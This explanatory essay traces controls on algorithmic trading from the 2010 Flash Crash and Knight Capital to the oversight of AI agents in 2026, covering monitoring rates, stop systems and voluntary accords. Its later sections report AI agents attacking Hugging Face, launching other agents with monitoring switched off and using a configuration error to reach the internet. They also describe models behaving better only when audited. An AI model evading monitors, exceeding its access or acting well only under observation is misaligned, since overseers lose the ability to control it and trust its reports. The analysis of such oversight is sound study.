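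## Algorithmic trading and the controls added after 2010

In 1987, a fund manager who doubted a model's sell order could still hold it back. Twenty years later, programs in US markets were pricing, sending and cancelling orders faster than a person could read one, so a check on them had to work before anyone noticed a problem. Regulators and exchanges have tried to build such checks since 2010, and several failures have tested them.

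### How programs took over the trade

Automation in trading began with delivering orders. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) started routing orders electronically in 1976. A computer delivered small orders to the specialist on the floor, who still decided how to fill them. During the 1990s, new electronic markets began using software to match buyers and sellers, with no dealer in between.

Software took over quoting prices next. In 2001 US exchanges finished switching from sixteenths of a dollar to cents, which cut the smallest gap between buying and selling prices from 6.25 cents to one cent. Updating thousands of quotes for such small margins suited software better than people. In 2003 the NYSE began publishing a new quote automatically whenever its orders changed, instead of relying on the specialist's clerk.

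The SEC removed the floor's main remaining protection with Regulation NMS, a set of rules it adopted in 2005. Under the earlier rules, other markets could not trade at a worse price than the one available on the NYSE floor, even if a person there had to respond to the order. The new rules protected only prices that a computer could trade against immediately. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) describes what happened to trading in NYSE-listed shares.

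| Measure | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the trading | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time to fill a small order on the NYSE | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The SEC cautioned that these figures did not show whether the market had become better or worse for long-term investors. In 2008 the NYSE replaced its specialists with market makers who had fewer privileges.

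By then many programs also decided whether to trade at all. High-frequency trading firms run programs that buy and sell thousands of times a day and end the day owning almost nothing. CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, wrote in June 2010 that "the intervention of the human hand is not required" once a trading algorithm is running, though it advised firms to watch closely. These programs had operational control. Automation has since spread further. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, found that the automated share of trading had risen in every product they studied except a Nasdaq index future (CFTC 2019).

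### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 600 points in five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. About $1 trillion of market value temporarily disappeared, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*.

The official account is CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which the two agencies' staff published that September. It starts with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shares against a fall. The company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program followed one rule:

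contracts to sell = 9% × contracts traded in the previous minute

The program took no account of price or time. Each minute, it tried to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the minute before, so if 100,000 had changed hands, it tried to sell 9,000. High volume can mean that there are plenty of buyers, but it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which allowed the program to sell faster when hardly anyone wanted to keep what it sold.

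This sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once spent more than five hours selling as many contracts, using traders and several programs that factored in price and time.

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts to sell |
| 2:45:28 | It has sold about 35,000 contracts; buy orders are below 1% of their level that morning; the Chicago exchange pauses E-mini trading |
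| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the fall |

The five-second pause was automatic. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell if the price falls to a set level, so one sale can trigger the next. The exchange's software halted trading if these orders were about to push the E-mini more than six points (roughly half a percent) beyond its last price. During the pause, traders could enter or cancel orders but not trade, and the market then reopened with an auction. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting than before. The pause ended the fall even though the sell program was still running. The exchange had built this check before the crash, which is evidence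 that industries don't build checks only after disasters.

Share trading had no such check across all exchanges. The NYSE slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too fast, but other exchanges kept trading them. As trading firms' programs paused, the only quotes left for some shares were "stub quotes", absurd prices such as one cent that dealers had entered to meet a duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels, and exchanges later cancelled them.

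### The dispute over causes

The official report said high-frequency traders had first bought from the sell program and then sold aggressively. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade over four days to test how much these traders' behaviour had changed. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, and classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders.

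These 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund's order was more than twelve times what the two groups could absorb. High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts as prices plunged just before the pause. But the relationship between their holdings and price changes was the same as on the three days before, whereas the slower market makers' behaviour changed. So the fast traders probably didn't abandon their usual role. But in that role they rarely held many contracts for long, and a market full of such traders can look much better able to absorb a large sale than it is.

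Kirilenko and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of the price changes. The official report relied partly on an early version of their work, so the two accounts are not independent. They also note rival explanations. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program had only waited for buyers to come to it. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available, and suggested that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index had broken down.

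In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his family's home in London, with trying to push prices down by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. But according to the charges, he had turned off his program about five minutes before the trading pause, so his orders can't fully explain the 2010 flash crash.

Investigators had struggled to assemble the facts. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported that trading happened in microseconds, while data collection was neither standardised nor fully automated. The agencies took nearly five months to explain about half an hour of trading. In 2012 the SEC ordered a single audit trail for US share and options orders, but brokers only began reporting to it in 2020.

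### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, whose heavy losses on 1 August 2012 forced it to sell itself, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fault was in its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
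2. In 2005 its engineers moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. They didn't test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for an NYSE scheme for small investors. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.
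5. On 1 August, orders with that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server.

If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time, Power Peg should have stopped after ten purchases. Without the count, it kept buying. Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but the messages weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

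Nobody had instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those too. The final loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If losses had built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have saved the firm about $400 million, even if nobody understood the fault yet.

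The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010 to guard against this danger, had applied to Knight since July 2011. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm complied, but they had mostly listed its existing controls and hadn't asked what would happen if the router failed. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

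A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that computerised trading has caused relatively few problems for its size, partly because firms learn from every incident. Knight's history counts against the claim about learning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but, the SEC found, didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

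### The new controls

Regulators and exchanges introduced four main kinds of control after the Flash Crash.

| Control | Failure it addresses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (US, 2010) | A broker or its customer floods the market with orders | The broker's software blocks orders that are too large, badly priced, duplicated or beyond a set amount of capital |
| Price bands (US, from 2013) | A share trades at an absurd price | Exchanges refuse trades too far from the recent average |
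| System-integrity rules (US, 2014) | An exchange's own technology fails | Exchanges and other key market systems test their technology, keep backups and report failures |
| Testing and kill switches (EU, 2018) | A firm can't stop its own program | Trading firms test algorithms before use and can cancel all their waiting orders at once |

The price bands replaced a simpler measure. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial under which exchanges stopped trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains. A single mistaken trade could trigger that halt. The newer mechanism, which the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* calls "Limit Up-Limit Down", prevents such trades. If a large company's shares have averaged $40 over five minutes and the band is 5%, nobody can trade them below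 $38 or above $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading halts for five minutes.

Price bands alone probably wouldn't have saved Knight. The SEC found that Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks. Bands might have paused trading in some of those, but Knight was also trading 79 others. It needed a limit on its total position. A kill switch could also have stopped its orders, but would have left Knight holding billions of dollars in unwanted shares. Firms have reason to hesitate to use one, because cancelling every order can leave other positions unprotected. The European rules therefore also require staff to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds.

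The rules for exchanges' own systems gained support after a fault in a Nasdaq data feed stopped trading for about three hours in August 2013. WatersTechnology's *SEC Chief to Summon Industry Heads After Tech Outages* quotes the SEC's chair promising to advance a proposal made earlier that year. The final rules didn't cover brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending them to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The CFTC, which regulates the market where the Flash Crash began, proposed detailed rules for trading algorithms in 2015 but replaced them in 2020 with three broad principles for exchanges.

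### 24 August 2015

The price bands faced their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy spread through world markets. Before New York opened, E-mini futures had already fallen by their 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. An estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* puts about 85% of them in exchange-traded funds.

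These funds trade like shares, and arbitrageurs normally keep their prices close to the value of the funds' holdings. When some of the underlying shares had not opened or had halted, arbitrageurs couldn't value a fund reliably or hedge their trades in it. Many held back, so the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, and trading in those funds halted too.

The way exchanges set the first band of the day made this worse. If a fund had no trade in the opening auction, the exchange based the band on the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Suppose a fund is worth $50, but in the confusion the best offers are to buy at $20 and sell at $52. The midpoint is $36, so a 10% band runs from $32.40 to $39.60. Nobody can trade the fund at its true value, and a recovery towards $50 triggers a halt.

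According to an SEC document, the exchanges found that most of the halts were in securities with no opening trade. From July 2016 they used the previous day's closing price in such cases. Exchanges had also reopened trading in different ways, and Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) describes their agreement on a common approach. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, blamed the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. It had an interest in that conclusion, but the exchanges' changes partly support it.

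### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares. He typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the one for value, which created an order worth $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to a selling algorithm. The trader cancelled the order after about 15 minutes, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and European prices had briefly dropped.

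A pop-up showed the trader 711 alerts, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and he could dismiss them all without scrolling down. Citigroup had no hard limit that would have rejected the whole order. UK regulators fined the bank nearly £62 million in 2024.

Citigroup's controls worked better than Knight's, since they stopped more than half the order automatically and the trader could cancel the rest. The algorithm also helped, because it was designed to spread sales over the day and had sold less than 1% of what it received. A program that sold as fast as the one in the Flash Crash would have left the trader much less time.

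### Whether fast trading helps investors

Regulators have mostly tried to contain fast trading rather than ban it, partly because it seems to help on ordinary days. The NYSE introduced automatic quotes in 2003 for a few shares at a time, which let Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld compare shares that had them with shares that didn't. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. The comparison helped separate this effect from that of trading in cents, which had already narrowed the gap for every share.

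The evidence on crises is less favourable. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders usually trade against an extreme price move in a single share, which helps to steady the price, but add to the pressure on prices when several shares move sharply at once. SEC staff (2020) reviewed such studies for Congress and concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some kinds could worsen periods of stress.

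Speed also costs investors money on calm days. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied London Stock Exchange messages and found that firms raced to trade on the same information about once a minute in each large share, with races typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The researchers estimated that eliminating these races would cut investors' trading costs by about 17%. Investors may therefore have gained from automation overall but not from its latest increases in speed.

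### Programs that learn to trade

The controls on older algorithms depend on a firm being able to test a program and predict roughly what it will do. That is harder with machine learning, in which a program works out its own strategy from data or by trial and error. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending it. The committee also worried that many firms might rely on similar models and sell at the same time.

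In 2025, the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported that simulated trading programs that learned by trial and error came to hold back from competing with each other, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. The programs didn't communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. A simulated market is much simpler than a real one, so the result doesn't show that this happens in real markets. If it did, neither a price band nor a capital limit would detect it, because every order could be small and reasonably priced.

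In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance and called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed for AI. Such tests could put many firms through the same market shock, whereas a firm testing alone can't see how its competitors' programs would respond.

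## What AI agents are allowed to do in 2026 and who checks them

AI agents do many kinds of work, unlike the trading programs of 2010, which each did one narrow job. The companies that build these agents use tens of thousands of them to develop their next models. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) separately examine how far agents have taken over this work, the review of it, and the decisions about what to do next. Their employer, Apollo Research, has tested monitoring tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could gain from the outside assessments it recommends. Most of the paper's figures come from the AI companies, and each company chooses what to measure.

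### The work

All of these figures are self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Figure | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code written by its model, Claude | Over 90%, November 2026 | Share of the code added to the company's main codebase |
| Anthropic | Research work at "AI collaborates" or above | Over 90%, August 2026 | At this level, agents do large parts of a task under close direction, and people make the decisions and combine the parts |
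| Anthropic | Research work that Claude "leads" | 26%, August 2026; under 1% in February | Agents do most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve |
| OpenAI | Agent effort in research | 5.7 workdays, November 2026 | Agent workdays for each human workday |

The share of code says little about authority, because it doesn't show who approves the changes.

The share of work that Claude "leads" is more informative. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a training program run faster. The agent finds the slow parts, rewrites them, tests the result and tries again if a test fails. The engineer looks in occasionally and approves the final version. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the new version goes into use only if she agrees. But the agent takes many of the steps by itself.

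Anthropic also reported that Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured. But the company used its own models to rate this, and it published only overall shares. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, agents could lead every task in some lines of research even if their overall share is 26%.

### The review

Dedicated safety reviewers see very little of what the agents do. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its agents' coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 of them (between 0.001% and 0.01%) triggered alerts to staff. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests.

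People seem to read an even smaller share of transcripts at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues calculated the share from two of the company's reports. AI monitors on its most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 session transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50–100 million. Staff read about 50 of them, or roughly one in every one to two million.

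These percentages leave out engineers' ordinary checks on code. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company says Claude's sessions wait for a person about 80% of the time. People are therefore still approving a lot of work. It is less clear how well they review it, since Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

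Hiring more safety reviewers would hardly change the share of transcripts that people read. If each transcript took ten minutes, reading 1% of 50 million a week would need about 2,100 full-time staff. AI monitors are therefore the main check. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every problem that employees reported separately, but employees could report only the problems they noticed. A monitor may also have the same blind spots as the agents it monitors, and some of OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off.

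Nobody has published an earlier figure for comparison, so this evidence doesn't show that human review has declined. The share of agents' work that people review would fall even if reviewers read as much as ever, because agents do more. A better test, as with a loan reviewer, is to plant mistakes, and Pistillo and colleagues propose counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. US airport screeners are already tested this way, with fictitious weapons shown on their X-ray screens. Apollo has run similar tests on AI monitors, but no company has published one of its human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not evaluate human review extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

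In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly described coding tools that loosen one human check by letting an AI reviewer approve an agent's actions in place of the user. OpenAI cautions that its version does not guarantee security.

### The decisions

Senior staff still decide whether to release a model, and agents have made the least progress in taking over such decisions. The summary of Apollo's report claims that companies increasingly hand safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents, but the evidence in the report is mostly about research choices. In one Anthropic project, for example, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about a system that could develop its own successor.

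A person who makes the final decision may still follow the machine. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour 86% of the time. That looks like the deference Skitka found in her flight simulator, but the figure means little unless we know how often people would have picked that option anyway.

The companies have also kept the ability to change the rules. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but it hasn't said which. Until it publishes a list, outsiders can't tell whether it later removes any. In February 2026 it had already dropped a related pledge, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. It did so publicly, under competitive pressure and before the year's main incidents.

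### Caution in finance

Banks and insurers have given AI much less authority. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms about their uses of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) reports that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The Stack reports that most of the systems did work of low importance to the firm.

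The two regulators published a new edition of their survey on 26 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions for people to decide on and carry out, much as the FAA's SMART tool does. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments.

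The earlier 2% is a share of AI uses and the later 2% is a share of firms, so the matching figures don't show that nothing changed. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings are generally based on 105 full responses, so the later 2% is probably about two firms. Counting firms can also mislead. The ten largest respondents accounted for 62% of the AI systems that matter most to respondents' businesses, but if one of them gave its agents more authority, the percentage of firms would hardly change.

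Another survey seems to contradict this one. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. Much of the gap may come from the wording. An agent that answers customers' questions without approval has some autonomy, but few people would call that broad autonomy.

This caution fits the view that firms extend authority slowly in risky work. UK firms also have a legal reason to be cautious, because the FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. But the FCA found that some firms added governance only after deployment or did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*.

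The caution may not last in its present form. Participants from regulated firms questioned whether keeping a person in the loop makes sense for agents, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. Members of the AI Consortium, which advises the Bank, suggested preset circuit breakers for some riskier uses, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In April the Bank said firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the financial system, but that this could change quickly. It is also testing whether AI could worsen a sell-off by causing many firms to sell together, as CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports. This work began before the failure it is meant to prevent, but so far it has produced suggestions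 and tests rather than rules.

### The incidents of 2026

AI companies had fewer barriers when their own agents got out of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation, investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

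Other companies had similar problems. Pistillo and colleagues cite disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into systems, and press reports that Google's models had done the same. All the incidents they list began with models in use inside the companies, where checks on public releases don't apply.

OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack and paused more in September. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the second pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time an AI monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours, more than three times as long as Knight Capital's faulty router ran in 2012.

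OpenAI has since built a central stop system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A model can produce output only while it has permission from Control Room, and it stops within 35 seconds of a decision to withdraw that permission. A monitor can trigger the stop without waiting for a person. If Control Room fails, the most advanced research models can't run until it is working again. Every task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

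These events mostly support the view that industries build serious checks after failures. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that known methods would have prevented the July attack, so OpenAI could have acted earlier. But the monitor that caught the September incident was already running. The new stop system could also limit damage from many kinds of fault, not just the one that caused the last incident.

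The companies also held some models back. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to get more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether the safety work went quickly or commercial pressure shortened the delay. Anthropic put off the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and says the decision was unrelated to any incident. Employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public, but neither company has announced a general halt.

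### Who can enforce the checks

| Check | When it began or changed | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| AI monitors on agents' work | In use before July 2026 | The company |
| A user's approval of an agent's actions | AI approval offered as an alternative in spring 2026 | The company or the user |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Dropped in February 2026 | Nobody |
| OpenAI's stop system and ban on internet access in training | Added after the September incident | The company |
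| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody |
| State laws requiring safety frameworks and reports | California's passed in 2025; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | The states |
| Senior managers' accountability in UK finance | In force before 2026 | The FCA |

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making it legally binding. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their boards' review committees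 will only "aim" to meet by the January date, according to wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, which has some of the weaknesses of letting Boeing's employees approve Boeing's designs. Access is also a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far. Most of the decisive evidence was blacked out in the published version, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

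Two bills introduced in Congress in July would give federal officials emergency powers over AI systems. Existing laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much review or decision-making they have handed to agents. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already has powers it can use over financial firms, and in October it said its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. That would bring UK finance closer to aviation, where people routinely learn from near misses, though firms would still report to a body that can punish them.

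OpenAI has proposed limits on what AI systems are capable of, as well as on what they are allowed to do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders argue that even a system that shares people's aims could escape their control if its capabilities far exceeded what they can understand. If they are right, limiting what systems are allowed to do may not be enough. Under the proposal, companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a set level of capability. OpenAI says common standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to rivals, as it says it did during its own pause. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. They would be based partly on how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores.

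## Whether the older record is a guide to AI

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from the history of automated trading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for gradually losing control of AI, because the crash took minutes but followed years in which traders handed their work to programs. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses trading firms as a model for governing AI, because circuit breakers and position limits restrain their programs automatically. Both papers argue by analogy, so it matters what makes an analogy reliable.

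### The argument in steps

In outline, the argument from history runs as follows:

1. Autopilots, credit scores and trading programs resemble AI agents in the relevant respects.
2. The checks on those older systems fared in a certain way.
3. The checks on AI agents will therefore probably fare in a similar way.

Reasoning from older automated systems to AI is an argument by analogy, so its conclusion isn't certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such an argument may show that its conclusion is probable, or only that it is worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and its crooked path. He knew that pointed metal attracted electricity, so he suggested that it might attract lightning too, and called for an experiment.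 In the same way, the history of autopilots can suggest what an AI company might test.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which similarities are relevant. Many have nothing to do with the conclusion, so counting them doesn't work. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two conditions. The older case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and the new case must have no critical difference that would break that connection. Knight Capital's losses grew because its router traded faster than staff could find the fault. An AI agent that deletes files faster than its supervisor can work out why is similar in the relevant way, even though it doesn't trade. A trading agent that waits for approval before each order is not similar in that way, because it can't trade faster than people approve its orders.

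The history therefore supplies several separate arguments, each with its own connection.

| What happened | Why it happened | What would also have to be true of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulator missed events that their computer missed | The computer was usually right, so they watched the gauges less closely | Agents are usually right, and companies rely on people to catch the exceptions |
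| Knight Capital's staff could not contain its router | It traded faster than they could find the fault | Agents do damage faster than people can diagnose it |
| The FAA approved MCAS without recognising the danger | Boeing controlled the information and made the system more powerful during the review | Developers control what reviewers see and keep changing the system |
| Boeing limited MCAS before the 737 MAX flew passengers again | The FAA could keep the aircraft on the ground | Somebody can stop an AI system until its maker repairs it |

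### How AI agents differ

An autopilot did one job, so engineers could define failure in advance and count how often it happened. An AI agent may repair a program and then negotiate with a supplier. A thousand successful repairs are little evidence that it negotiates well, and the rule that *n* successes exclude failure rates above about 3/*n* applies only to tasks of the same kind. There is therefore less reason to expect agents to earn authority as autopilots did, by proving themselves at a narrow job. The argument about inattention still applies, and a reviewer who has to check many kinds of work is less likely to be an expert in all of them.

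The record applies most directly to agents that take over an old job, such as trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that academic trading schemes built on language models lack controls that are already mandatory for algorithmic trading. A firm that used one would have to add those controls, but they may not be enough. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes research in which trading agents that plan ahead learn to create price bubbles and profit from them. It warns that harmful coordination can arise without anyone's instruction, in which case neither software that enforces fixed rules nor an inquiry into people's intentions would detect it.

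Agents also have more general tools. MCAS could only move the stabiliser, so engineers could work through the consequences. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of ten steps has more than 10 trillion possible sequences (20^10), not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Engineers can no longer practically list every possible failure and rate its severity, as they do for aircraft.

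Limits on authority carry over to AI better, because a $50,000 cap on payments works however the agent decided on the payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes separate permissions for the data an agent may read, the inferences it may make, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Software would enforce most of these when the agent acts. But an AI agent may look for a way around its limits, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, and no autopilot ever did that.

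The power to stop a system is also weaker for AI. A regulator can ground a fleet and an exchange can halt a market, but most of the rules for AI agents are voluntary or depend on the company that built the agent. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found important differences between governing physical and non-physical assets. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

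Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If a model runs only on its maker's servers, the company can stop every copy at once, which is faster than grounding a fleet of aircraft. The argument that a failure will lead to a repair therefore holds best for models that run only on their makers' servers, and only if someone can make the company stop them.

AI is also changing faster. Aviation took 51 years to get from Sperry's stabiliser to an automatic touchdown with passengers aboard, while the share of Anthropic's research work that its model leads rose from under 1% to about a quarter in six months. The United States grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. A developer that released a new model every four months would release five in that time, and a repair designed for the first might not work for the fifth.

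Speed, however, weakens the argument about lost skills. People take years to forget how to do a job, so a few months of working with agents can't have caused much skill loss yet, though attention can lapse much sooner. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that reviewers may still sound competent long after they can no longer do equivalent work themselves.

The most damaging difference is that AI agents may be able to model the people who check them. Unlike a faulty sensor, an AI system might behave better when an inspector is watching. In May 2026 Apollo Research warned that a model's awareness of being evaluated can undermine security assessments. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments, 1% of them wrong, and auditors check 500. They should find about five errors. If the agent can tell which payments they will check and is careful only with those, they will find none and wrongly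 conclude from the 3/*n* rule that its error rate is below 0.6%. Certification, testing and audits all depend on a system behaving the same way when nobody is checking.

*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes letting an AI system make decisions from trusting it not to betray its users when it could. An airline lets an autopilot make decisions but never has to trust it in this way.

In older cases where an overseer was deceived, people were responsible. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) recalls Nick Leeson, a trader who hid the losses that brought down Barings Bank in 1995. His managers had let him control both the trading and the office that processed the trades. The history of fraud may be a better guide than the history of autopilots to agents that can anticipate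 their overseers. A standard lesson from fraud is that nobody should keep the only record of their own work.

### Where AI is easier to check

AI has some advantages over the older systems. Spinellis recommends controls such as tests, audit trails and easily reversible actions, and these are cheaper in software than they were in the older industries.

The flash crash took a long time to explain, partly because nobody collected trading data in a standard form. An AI developer can log every command its agents issue in one format. It can also run the same task 1,500 times, which gives it a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 500 runs. The developer can start each run fresh, whereas a pilot who repeats a simulator test remembers the first attempt. A repair can take years to reach every aircraft of one type, but a developer can update every copy of a model on its servers within a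 day.

These advantages suggest that checks on AI could work better than the older ones, if companies use them. But a log helps only if someone can interpret it, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that researchers have no shared categories for where in an agent a failure occurred. Replaying a task also reveals less if the agent recognises the test.

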